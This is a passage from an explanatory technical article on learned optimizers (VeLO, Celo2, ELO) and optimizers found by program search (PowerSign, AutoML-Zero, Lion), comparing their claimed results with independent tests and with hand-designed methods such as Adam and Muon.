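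Suppose the outer loop trains the step size $\eta$ on a valley with $h=1$, and each inner run starts at $w=1$ and lasts three steps. With $\eta=0.5$, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the final loss is 0.0078. With $\eta=0.6$, the final loss is 0.0020, so the outer loop keeps raising $\eta$ until it reaches 1. The first step then takes the weight exactly to zero, which no optimizer could improve on for this task.

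On a valley with $h=2.5$, the same rule multiplies the weight by $1-2.5=-1.5$ at every step. The weight jumps across the valley and lands farther up the other side each time. After ten steps it is about 58 times as far from the bottom as at the start, and the loss is more than 3,000 times as high. A step size of 1 works only for $h$ between 0 and 2, and meta-training on $h=1$ alone does not reveal that limit.

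One remedy is to meta-train on more varied tasks. A step size of 0.57 shrinks the weight equally fast on both valleys:

| Step size and valley | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on $h=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, on $h=2.5$ | 1 | −1.50 | 2.25 | −3.38 | 5.06 |
| 0.57, on $h=1$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.57, on $h=2.5$ | 1 | −0.43 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

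The compromise is slower on $h=1$ and still diverges on any valley with $h$ above 3.5, so broader meta-training moves the limit but doesn't remove it.

The other remedy is to give the rule more information and a memory. On the valley with $h=2.5$, a cautious first step of size 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 0.75 and the gradient from 2.5 to 1.875. The gradient fell by 0.625 while the weight moved 0.25, so the steepness is 0.625/0.25 = 2.5 and the right step size is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The next step lands on zero. This rule works for every $h$ as long as the first step is not wildly wrong. Real networks have millions of weights that affect each other, gradients that change from batch to batch, and valleys whose shape changes along the way, so no formula this simple works for them. VeLO combines the two remedies at a very large scale.

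### Why VeLO's outer loop avoids backpropagation

Researchers normally compute a network's gradients with backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how each number affected the result. They can also apply it to the outer loop by treating a whole inner training run as one long calculation, but this causes problems because each inner step multiplies the effect of the steps before it.

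In the one-weight example, a small change in $\eta$ changes the final weight by $Nh(1-\eta h)^{N-1}$ times as much, ignoring the sign. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> with $\eta=1$ and $h=2.5$, and about 10<sup>−28</sup> with $\eta=0.5$ and $h=1$. The outer loop's gradients would therefore be either enormous or practically zero. Backpropagation also has to keep the inner run's intermediate states in memory.

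Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used evolution strategies instead. The method adds small random changes to $\theta$, completes an inner run with each change, and compares the final losses:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the final loss of the inner run, $\epsilon_i$ is a random change with typical size $\sigma$, and $P$ is the number of changes tried. In the three-step example at $\eta=0.5$, a change of 0.1 with $\sigma=0.1$ requires only two ordinary training runs, one at 0.6 and one at 0.4. Their final losses are 0.0020 and 0.0233, and the formula gives −0.106. The exact gradient is −0.094, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

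Because the formula samples a neighbourhood of $\theta$, the estimate is for a smoothed version of the loss, in which cliffs and flat stretches partly average out. Metz and colleagues consider this smoothing the main benefit, because meta-training without it is often extremely unstable. The method takes a lot of compute. Earlier projects reduced this by updating $\theta$ after short segments of an inner run, but the VeLO team trained every network to completion for each estimate because they wanted to lower the final loss.

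### What Google built

An optimizer has to update every weight at every training step, so running a large network for each weight would take more computation than the training it was meant to speed up. VeLO splits the job between two networks. A recurrent network, an LSTM with 512 hidden units, runs once per step for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). A tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each runs for every weight.

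At each training step, VeLO does the following:

1. For each tensor, it summarises the recent gradients and squared gradients and computes whether the training loss is rising or falling, over several time spans.
2. The LSTM takes in these summaries, along with the fraction of training that remains and a signal pooled from the LSTMs of all the other tensors.
3. The LSTM outputs a number that scales the step for the whole tensor and a recipe for mixing a stored set of tiny networks into one.
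4. The mixed network takes in the gradient history of each weight in the tensor and outputs that weight's update.

A network with 100 million weights may have only a few hundred tensors, so the compute-heavy LSTM runs a few hundred times per step while the tiny network runs 100 million times. Earlier designs fed the per-tensor network's output to the per-weight network as extra inputs, which slowed the per-weight network. In VeLO, the LSTM instead generates the tiny network's weights, so VeLO can treat each tensor differently without extra computation per weight.

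For meta-training, the team wrote a program that generates training tasks at random. It picks a type of network, a dataset, a loss and a size, and sometimes alters the task further, for example by lowering the numerical precision. The networks include image classifiers, Transformers, recurrent language models and small learned optimizers, which the team added in the hope that VeLO might later train its own successor. Nearly all of these networks are tiny. The plain fully connected ones have at most four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units and classify images between 4 and 32 pixels on a side.

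Losses on different tasks have different scales, so the team rescaled each task's outer gradient to the same length before averaging. Meta-training started with short runs on small networks and moved to longer runs on larger ones. It used 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips around the world for about four weeks, about 4,000 TPU-months in total. According to a later paper on learned optimizers, that is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

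VeLO users don't set a learning rate, but they have to state the number of training steps in advance. Because the outer loop rewarded only the final loss, the loss can stay flat or even rise in the middle of a run and then drop sharply just before the end. The step sizes warm up and then decay, as they do in human-designed schedules, although nobody programmed this. Within a single network, step sizes for different tensors can differ by a factor of a million.

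### The claims on 83 tasks

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on a set of 83 tasks called VeLOdrome, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO once per task. Their main baseline was Adam with 15 different learning rates, and they also tried 15 learning rates for each of 14 other hand-designed optimizers. The toughest baseline was NAdamW, a refinement of Adam, for which they tried 1,000 combinations of settings per task, including the learning-rate schedule.

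The speed measure was the number of steps tuned Adam needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. If Adam needed 20,000, VeLO counted as twice as fast. By this measure, VeLO was faster than tuned Adam on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than sixteen times as fast on over 14%. It also beat the 1,000-trial NAdamW search on more than 85% of the tasks. On its worst task, a recurrent language model with a large vocabulary, it came second among all the types of optimizer.

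These results are strong, and the comparison with 1,000 trials is the most impressive because it set one untuned run against a search that few practitioners could afford. But three features of the test favoured VeLO. The tasks resembled the meta-training tasks, as the team acknowledged. The score used the loss on the training examples, which VeLO's meta-training had targeted directly, while users mostly care about performance on new data. The score also counted steps rather than time, and a VeLO step takes longer than an Adam step.

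How much VeLO slows training depends on the network. Metz and colleagues found that its updates took about 46 times as long per weight as those of plain gradient descent. The optimizer's arithmetic is normally a small part of a training step, so they estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the training time for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. In practice, they found that the extra time ranged from negligible to a doubling of the total, mostly because of inefficient code.

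VeLO also worked on some tasks well outside its meta-training. On six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, it matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on all but one, a graph network. It roughly matched a hand-tuned Adam on a 200-million-weight Transformer that plays Atari games. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the team's usual optimizer did in 184,000.

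### Where VeLO broke down

VeLO's clearest limit was model size. Metz and colleagues found that above about 500 million weights, it fell behind tuned baselines and sometimes got worse outright. Only a few of its meta-training tasks had been even 5% that large. On vision Transformers, it kept up with an Adam recipe that engineers had refined for more than a year until the models reached 300 million weights, but it clearly trailed at 650 million.

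VeLO had more trouble with language models. Many runs with a 100-million-weight Transformer diverged because the values inside the network kept growing. Adding a small weight decay fixed this but gave users a setting to tune, which VeLO was meant to avoid. On a language model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay and did worse at each step than an untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although VeLO processed four times as much text per step.

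VeLO's performance also declined on long runs. The team had first meta-trained it on runs of up to 20,000 steps and then adapted it to runs of up to 200,000. On the crystal task, it was far better than the baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. For runs of 200,000 steps or more, it no longer beat the baseline and ended with a higher loss than it did in shorter runs.

VeLO also can't easily continue a finished run or fine-tune a model that another optimizer has trained. Every inner run in its meta-training started from random weights, and when the team resumed from trained weights with a fresh optimizer state, the loss immediately jumped. The team also tested VeLO on reinforcement learning by using it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With one training method, the robot walked but scored well below one trained with Adam, and with the other it only learned to stand still.

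Most of these failures resemble the valley with $h=2.5$, since they occur on tasks outside the range of meta-training. VeLO's range was much wider than a single valley, and its successes on new tasks show that it could work somewhat beyond that range. But the tasks too far outside it included training large language models, where a faster optimizer would have saved the most compute.

### An independent test

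A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023). They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a network that reconstructs MRI scans, a graph network that predicts molecular properties, and a model that predicts ad clicks. They compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two versions of gradient descent with momentum, all at default settings, and repeated each run three times.

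Given the same number of steps as the other optimizers, VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four workloads, the molecular one. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047. On held-out data it had the lowest loss only on ImageNet. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO was not consistently the best, even though the other optimizers were untuned.

They then measured how quickly each optimizer reached a fixed level of performance. In the MLCommons scoring system, an optimizer gets 1 if it is the fastest on every workload, and 0 if it never reaches the target or takes more than a set multiple of the fastest optimizer's time. For the last row of the table, they told VeLO to plan for only 75% of the available steps.

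| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Held-out target, by time | Held-out target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On training targets, Adam was the fastest on all four workloads. VeLO's score of zero by steps is a little harsh, because it did reach two of the four targets, in about one and a half times as many steps as Adam. On held-out data, the shortened VeLO had the best score, both by time and by steps. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. On some workloads, models start to do worse on new data if training continues too long, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss more slowly can score better by accident. This is plausible because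 VeLO's meta-training never used held-out data. VeLO may also find solutions that carry over better to new examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The results support the finding that VeLO did not speed up training, but on held-out data they are better for VeLO than the paper's title suggests.

The hidden setting the group found in VeLO is the number of training steps it is told to expect. On the advertising workload, VeLO reached the training target when told 75% of the benchmark's suggested steps and missed it when told 100%. On the molecule workload, it missed the target at 75% and reached it at 100%. A user with a time limit has to time VeLO on the hardware first to convert that limit into steps. This counts less against VeLO in a comparison with Adam, because Adam's learning-rate schedule also needs the length of the run. Rezk and colleagues set the schedules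 of their Adam variants to 75% of the suggested steps, so the VeLO runs told 75% are the fairer comparison.

Their timings also give an independent measure of VeLO's extra time per step. On the same hardware, a VeLO step took about 39% longer than a NAdamW step on the advertising model and about 18% longer than a momentum step on ImageNet. On the other two workloads the difference was negligible.

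### Reading the two studies together

The Edinburgh test covered only four workloads, while Google's covered 83 tasks and many larger experiments. The Edinburgh baselines were also weak. On ImageNet, VeLO classified 72.9% of held-out photographs correctly and the default NAdamW 71.5%, but Rezk and colleagues also report 77.4% in a row labeled only as hyperparameter optimization. VeLO's advantage on that workload would disappear against a properly tuned competitor. This strengthens their case against VeLO as a replacement for experts, but anyone without the time to tune might reasonably have picked VeLO for that job.

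The two studies' results differ most on the graph network for molecules. Metz and colleagues reported it as the only MLCommons workload on which VeLO did worse than tuned Adam. In the Edinburgh test, it was the only workload on which VeLO achieved a better training loss, but the Adam baseline there was untuned. The quality of the baseline decided the outcome, as it often did when searched architectures were compared with random ones.

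Rezk and colleagues attribute VeLO's weak results partly to differences between their workloads and its meta-training tasks, but they also say they picked workloads as close to those tasks as they could. If the workloads were close, VeLO beats hand-designed optimizers on a narrower range of problems than the 83 tasks suggest. Otherwise, the test adds little to the failures Google had already published.

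Whether VeLO was worth the 4,000 TPU-months (about 2.9 million TPU-hours) used to train it depends on how many people use it afterwards. A researcher who would otherwise try 15 learning rates on a one-hour VeLOdrome task saves 14 chip-hours by running VeLO once, so it would take more than 200,000 such projects to save as much compute as the training used. With larger models it would take far fewer projects, but VeLO's advantage faded as models grew.

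Later experiments with VeLO by other groups support its limits more than its speed. James Harrison, who led the final stages of the VeLO project, co-wrote a 2026 paper on meta-training whose introduction describes learned optimizers as still often worse than comparable hand-designed ones.

### Celo2: learn the direction, tune the size

By 2026 the research had moved from Google-scale computing to a single graphics card. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks that used 8×8-pixel images. An earlier version, Celo (2025), had taken 24 GPU-hours and did not quite match VeLO.

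Celo2 differs from VeLO mainly in what it leaves to the user. VeLO learns the direction of each update and also its size. Celo2 learns only the direction, and the user sets a learning rate and a schedule as with Adam. A tiny network with two layers of eight units proposes an update $\Delta$ for every weight in a tensor, and the program rescales the whole update to a standard size:

$$\Delta\leftarrow\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\text{rms}}},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\Delta-\eta\,\alpha\,w$$

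The denominator is the root mean square of the update's entries, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the weight decay. In the one-weight example, this rescaling turns every update into a step of length $\eta$ towards the bottom of the valley, so the steepness that made the learned step size fail no longer affects the step's length. With $\eta=0.1$, a weight that starts at 1 reaches zero in ten steps whether $h$ is 1, 2.5 or 1,000.

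During meta-training, the program also multiplies the weights of the practice networks by random factors, which widens the range of tasks with almost no extra computation. In the one-weight case, replacing $w$ with $1.58v$ turns a valley with $h=1$ into one with $h=2.5$, because $1.58^2\approx2.5$. When Moudgil and colleagues left out this step, the loss of a 30-million-weight language model trained with the resulting optimizer rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

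Celo2 also uses two techniques from people's recent work on optimizers. It uses Adam for certain weights, such as the embeddings that represent words. For the weight matrices, it uses a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. This step, called orthogonalization, evens out an update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

Moudgil and colleagues trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest was about a million times the size of the tasks in meta-training, and Celo2 trained it stably. In their results, Celo2 beat both VeLO and AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, although in places they call it only competitive with the two. When training a vision Transformer on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. On Atari games it did as well as AdamW, while VeLO's scores stalled far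 below. VeLO's own team had also seen it perform poorly in reinforcement learning.

Celo2 and Muon performed almost equally well on the 124-million-weight model. Muon's final loss was 3.3564. Celo2's was 3.3679 as designed and 3.3559 after the team added a scaling factor of 0.2 from a popular version of Muon. With that factor, the two optimizers differed only in the input to the orthogonalization step, which is a running average of gradients in Muon and the learned network's output in Celo2. Replacing the running average with the learned network therefore lowered the final loss by only 0.0005, though it may have helped earlier in training, since Celo2's loss was lower for most of the run.

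### ELO: practise the hard part of the run

Celo2's meta-training starts every inner run from random weights, so it spends most of its compute on the early steps of training, which a learned optimizer masters quickly. Problems tend to appear later in a run, when small errors have accumulated. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ELO, a method that redirects compute to later steps. ELO saves the state of an inner run at the point where its loss was lowest, before progress stopped or reversed. The next run has an 80% chance of starting from that saved state instead of from random weights.

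Sending a beginner straight to the hard part made meta-training unstable, so the team added a teacher. At first, the outer loop rewards the learned optimizer only for copying the updates of a hand-designed one. Over the course of meta-training, the reward shifts to lowering the loss itself:

$$L_{\text{meta}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitate}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{task}},\qquad \alpha \text{ rising from 0 to 1}$$

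The imitation term scores the direction and the size of an update separately, and giving 70% of the weight to direction worked best. Muon was the best teacher for an optimizer with Celo2's design.

Meta-training this version took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one Nvidia H100. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with ELO reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for both AdamW and plain Celo2. A vision Transformer trained with ELO reached 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW and 75.9% for Celo2. The Transformer's gain over AdamW is much larger than the variation across the three repeated runs. The team tuned the amount of image distortion separately for each optimizer because the learned ones needed more.

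On language models, ELO beat AdamW at all three sizes. It also beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues had used the two smaller models to make choices about ELO, picking the teacher by its results at 30 million weights and the 80% probability by results at 124 million. ELO therefore beat Muon only on the models that had influenced its design. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones do, and they suspect this is because they meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks.

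| Learned optimizer | Compute for meta-training | Largest language model tested | Result against Adam's family | Result against Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | about 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion weights | ahead on small models, behind untuned Adafactor at 8 billion | Muon did not exist yet |
| Celo2 (2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights | ahead of AdamW | about equal at 124 million |
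| Celo2 with ELO (2026) | 6.4 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights | ahead of AdamW | ahead at 30 and 124 million, behind at 1.3 billion |

Meta-training compute fell far more than search compute did from NASNet to DARTS, even allowing for the difference between chips, because people narrowed what the optimizer had to learn. They set the learning rate and schedule by hand, added normalization and orthogonalization, and in ELO's case supplied a hand-designed optimizer for the learned one to imitate. Each change made the learned optimizer more dependable on large models but reduced the part designed by machine.

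Moudgil and colleagues, who build learned optimizers, write that these "have seen limited practical adoption", and attribute this to the cost of meta-training and to failures outside the range it covered. Five months later, Huang and colleagues, who also build them, described hand-designed optimizers as "the dominant choice in practice". Companies may still be using learned optimizers privately, since they often keep their training methods secret. But the largest language model in either team's experiments had 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the 540 billion in PaLM, which Google had trained four years earlier.

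## What did searching over programs find, and how good is Lion?

VeLO and its successors store their update rule in the weights of a small network, which nobody can read and which adds computation to every training step. Other researchers, most of them at Google, searched instead for rules written as a formula or a few lines of code. An engineer can read such a rule, delete the parts that do nothing, and paste the rest into any training program.

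### Formulas from a menu

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller like NASNet's to write update rules. It makes five choices at a time: two inputs, a function to apply to each, and an operation that combines the results. The output can serve as an input for the next five choices, for up to four rounds. Other inputs include the gradient, running averages of the gradient and of its square, and the update that Adam would make. Bello and colleagues gave the controller only some of the options at a time, which still left between a million and 10<sup>11</sup> possible rules.

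To score a rule, the program briefly tried seven learning rates, then used the rule to train a two-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Scoring each rule took under ten minutes. A search on 100 ordinary processors usually finished within a day and used far less computation than Zoph and Le's architecture search.

Many of the best rules compared the sign of the gradient with the sign of the momentum, which is the running average of past gradients. Bello and colleagues named two families of them:

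$$\text{PowerSign: } \Delta=e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\,g \qquad \text{AddSign: } \Delta=\big(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\,g$$

Suppose the gradient $g$ is 0.5. If the momentum $m$ is also positive, PowerSign enlarges the gradient to 1.36 and AddSign doubles it to 1. If the momentum is negative, PowerSign shrinks the gradient to 0.18 and AddSign leaves the weight unchanged. Both rules take larger steps when the current gradient has the same sign as the average of recent gradients.

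PowerSign, an update rule found by one search, raised the ImageNet accuracy of the mobile-sized NASNet, a network found by another, from 73.5% to 73.9%. In Google's translation system, it scored half a BLEU point higher than Adam. On Penn Treebank, Adam reached a lower perplexity than PowerSign, 63.3 versus 64.8, although Bello and colleagues had set the tuning ranges by experimenting with Adam.

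The two rules did not perform as well on later networks. When another Google team tuned them for a small vision Transformer in 2023, both scored 77.4% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for AdamW. That team blamed the fixed menu, which let a rule use the momentum but not change how the momentum was computed.

### Whole algorithms from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search almost no ready-made parts. It represented a learning algorithm as a program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after the program has seen the correct answer. Each line applies one of 65 operations that people learn by the end of high school. These don't include derivatives, so a program that learns from gradients must compute them with its own code. Every program starts empty, and the search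 adds, removes and alters lines using ageing evolution, the method that had produced AmoebaNet.

Good programs are extremely rare in AutoML-Zero's search space. Only about one random program in ten million fit a simple linear relationship as well as the standard method, and on another simple task the rate was as low as one in 10<sup>12</sup>. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as often as random search on the linear task, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. In the DARTS space, by contrast, nearly any random network was good. AutoML-Zero is therefore evidence that search strategy matters when people have not already designed the space to contain mostly good candidates.

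The best-known result came from tasks whose answers a random two-layer network had generated. When the search used only one task, the evolved program contained that network's weights. With 100 tasks, storing one set of weights no longer worked, and evolution found a program that trains a two-layer network by backpropagation. But Real and colleagues had made this experiment easier by offering only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each function to match known solutions.

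AutoML-Zero removed that help. It evolved programs to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs apart, using 10,000 processes that each ran on one processor core, and a typical run lasted five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on small versions of the task. On the full-size photographs, the best program reached 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network, after both were tuned with the same amount of computation. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled each gradient to a standard length, and predicted with the sum of the weights from every training step. Researchers already knew all these techniques. By then, networks found by architecture search had passed 97% on all ten classes at once, but those networks depend on convolutions, which AutoML-Zero's simple search space could not express.

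People also had to do a lot of work on the evolved code. Sometimes a line computed a setting such as the learning rate by multiplying an unrelated variable by itself, because the result happened to suit the search tasks. Real and colleagues had to find these lines and replace them with constants that a user could tune.

### Lion: a search that starts from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches. They searched only for the optimizer, as Bello and colleagues had, but let it be a program of any length. The program receives the weights, the gradient, a learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update. Each line calls one of 45 mathematical functions (an appendix counts 43), such as square root, sign or a weighted average of two inputs.

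With 45 functions, five variables and two inputs per function, a ten-line program can take about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> forms, before counting the constants. Chen and colleagues tried two million random programs on a small task, and the best of them was still much worse than AdamW. So they started from AdamW instead. The search works as follows:

1. It fills a population of 1,000 with copies of AdamW.
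2. It picks two programs at random and copies the better one with a single change. The change inserts a random line, deletes a line, or replaces one input or constant in a line.
3. It checks the new program without running it. If the program contains an error, the search tries another change.
4. It computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint of how the program's outputs depend on its inputs. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the search reuses that program's score.
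5. Otherwise it scores the program by training a tiny network with it, which takes up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2 chip.
6. It adds the new program to the population and removes the oldest one.

The fingerprints saved most of the computation. Towards the end of a run, about 89% of new programs were duplicates. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000, which took about three days on 100 chips. Without the fingerprints, a run would have taken about a month. Chen and colleagues ran five searches and then another round starting from the best program so far, for a total of about 3,000 TPU V2 days. VeLO's meta-training took about 40 times as many chip-days, but it used a mix of chips, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

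To check whether evolution was merely tuning AdamW, a control experiment let the search change only AdamW's constants. Even with four times the computation, this restricted search did clearly worse on the tiny tasks than the full search, which could also write new code.

### Meta-overfitting

The tiny networks were a three-layer vision Transformer, trained on a tenth of ImageNet at 64 pixels a side, and a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Real training runs can be more than 10,000 times larger. To see how well the programs worked at larger scale, Chen and colleagues took the best ones from different points in a search and tested them on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy.

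At first, scores on the proxy task and the larger task rose together. Later, the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task fell. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, because the search has begun to exploit peculiarities of the proxy task. It began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, which produced a much better program. About half of the 50 runs began to meta-overfit early, and the runs that did so latest tended to produce the programs that carried over best. Proxy tasks have this weakness in general, but here it appears within a single search, so a longer search can return a worse optimizer.

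Their remedy was a funnel of larger tests. Programs that beat the baseline on the proxy moved to a task ten times larger, and those that also beat it there moved to one 100 times larger than the proxy. The funnel discards most bad programs with little compute, but it would never select an optimizer that helps only at large scale, because that optimizer would fail the first test on the proxy.

### What people removed

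The raw program behind Lion has 21 lines. Software removed the lines that had no effect on the result, leaving 12, and people then cut it to six. The table shows the 12-line version beside the published one. Here $g$ is the gradient, $w$ is the weight and $m$ is the stored momentum.

| Part of the rule | Discovered program | Published Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the gradient | limit its overall size, then take the arcsine of each entry | nothing |
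| Blend gradient and momentum | $c=0.9m+0.1g$ | $c=0.9m+0.1g$ |
| Choose the direction | square $c$, take the root, divide $c$ by it | $\text{sign}(c)$ |
| Update the momentum | $m\leftarrow 1.109c-0.109g$ | $m\leftarrow 0.99m+0.01g$ |
| Weight decay | add $0.46w$ | add $\lambda w$, with $\lambda$ left to the user |
| Scale the step | multiply by the schedule and by 0.0002 | multiply by the learning rate |
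| Leftover line | store a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrites | nothing |

Some of these changes are pure algebra. For example, three lines became one because dividing a number by the square root of its square gives its sign. Others had to be tested, and Chen and colleagues saw no loss in quality after removing the arcsine and the limit on the gradient's size.

The change to the momentum involves a judgement as well as algebra. If we substitute the blend $c$ into the discovered rule, the new momentum is the old one times 0.9 × 1.109, or 0.998, plus a small multiple of the gradient. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. A factor of 0.998 averages over more than 500 past steps, and a factor of 0.99 over about 100. The published Lion therefore has a much shorter memory than the program the search found.

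When the proxy task had less training data, the search tended to find programs that guard better against overfitting. Shorter searches found simple variants of AdamW, including two close to AdaGrad and AdaBelief, which people had designed years earlier.

### One step of Lion

The published rule fits on one line:

$$c=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c)+\lambda w\big),\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)g$$

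By default, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Suppose that for one weight the gradient is 0.5 and the momentum is −0.1. The blend is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.04. Lion uses only its sign, so with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, the weight rises by 0.0001. It would have risen by the same amount if the blend had been −0.004 or −40. The momentum then becomes 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.094.

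The current gradient points the other way. If it stays at 0.5, Lion raises the weight for eight steps and begins to lower it on the ninth. A simpler rule that takes the sign of an ordinary running average would start lowering the weight on the second step with a factor of 0.9, and on the nineteenth with 0.99. Lion's two factors let it keep a long history of gradients while still responding fairly quickly to new ones.

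That simpler rule is older than Lion. Rprop used the signs of gradients in 1993, and signSGD revived the idea in 2018, mainly to reduce the data that machines exchange when they train a network together. Chen and colleagues tested the simpler rule on a medium-sized vision Transformer. It reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a factor of 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, while AdamW reached 80.1% and Lion 80.8%. Lion's original part is how it handles momentum, which differs from the older rule by one line and raised accuracy on this network by about a point.

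Because the sign discards the size of the blend, Lion usually takes larger steps than AdamW at the same learning rate. Users therefore need a smaller learning rate, typically a tenth of AdamW's in the published experiments, and a correspondingly larger weight decay.

### What Google claimed for it

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the optimizers they compared it with, which makes the comparison fairer than many in this field. When memory was limited, they used Adafactor instead of AdamW.

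| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, medium vision Transformer, mild distortion of the photographs | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| The same network, strong distortion | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| ImageNet without training on its labels, large image-and-text model | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average of 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |
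| The same model, average of three question-answering tasks | 24.1 (Adafactor) | 24.7 |

The "up to 2%" gain on ImageNet comes from the first row, and strong distortion reduces it to about 0.65 points. Most engineers would use strong distortion, since it raises both optimizers' accuracy by more than three points.

The claim of up to five times less compute comes from preliminary training on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million photographs. A large vision Transformer trained with Lion for seven epochs scored 90.43% on a relabelled version of the ImageNet test, while a huge one trained with AdamW for 14 epochs scored 90.27%. Much of the saving comes from the smaller network. It is fairer to compare the optimizers on the same large network, which scored 90.11% after 14 epochs with AdamW. Lion therefore still did better with half the training.

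Lion also saves memory and usually runs 2% to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor. Google deployed it in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads.

When Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 731 million weights on a collection of books, Lion needed half as many steps as AdamW. When they trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a much larger and cleaner collection, they saw no difference in perplexity at any point in training. The small gains in the last two rows of the table come from these larger models, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is very large and high-quality.

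Lion's advantage over AdamW also depends on the number of examples per step. For the medium vision Transformer, AdamW worked best with 256 photographs per step and Lion with 4,096. At 32,000, Lion led by 2.5 points. With fewer than 64, Chen and colleagues expect no advantage, because the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" also lists limits of the search. The functions it can use resemble those in existing optimizers, which biases it towards similar rules, and it lacks the ones needed for more advanced methods that treat a layer's weights as a matrix.

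### Muon, which the search could not have written

Lion and Adam update each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024, works on a layer's whole weight matrix. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrices and evens out the strengths of that average's directions with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. Celo2 borrows this evening-out step. In its simplest form, each round of the procedure turns a direction's strength $s$ into $1.5s-0.5s^3$. A direction of strength 1 stays at 1, while one of strength 0.2 grows to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94, and passes 0.99 on the sixth round. The network then learns in the weak directions as well as the strong ones. Multiplying the matrix by itself and its transpose has this effect on all the directions at once, so the program never has to find them. Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company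 Moonshot AI, is documented as using a variant called MuonClip.

Lion's search could not have produced Muon, because its list of functions contains no matrix multiplication. The search found a good rule among those that treat each weight separately. But the people who chose the functions had excluded the family of optimizers that later did best, just as the designers of architecture search spaces had excluded the Transformer.

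### Tests by outsiders

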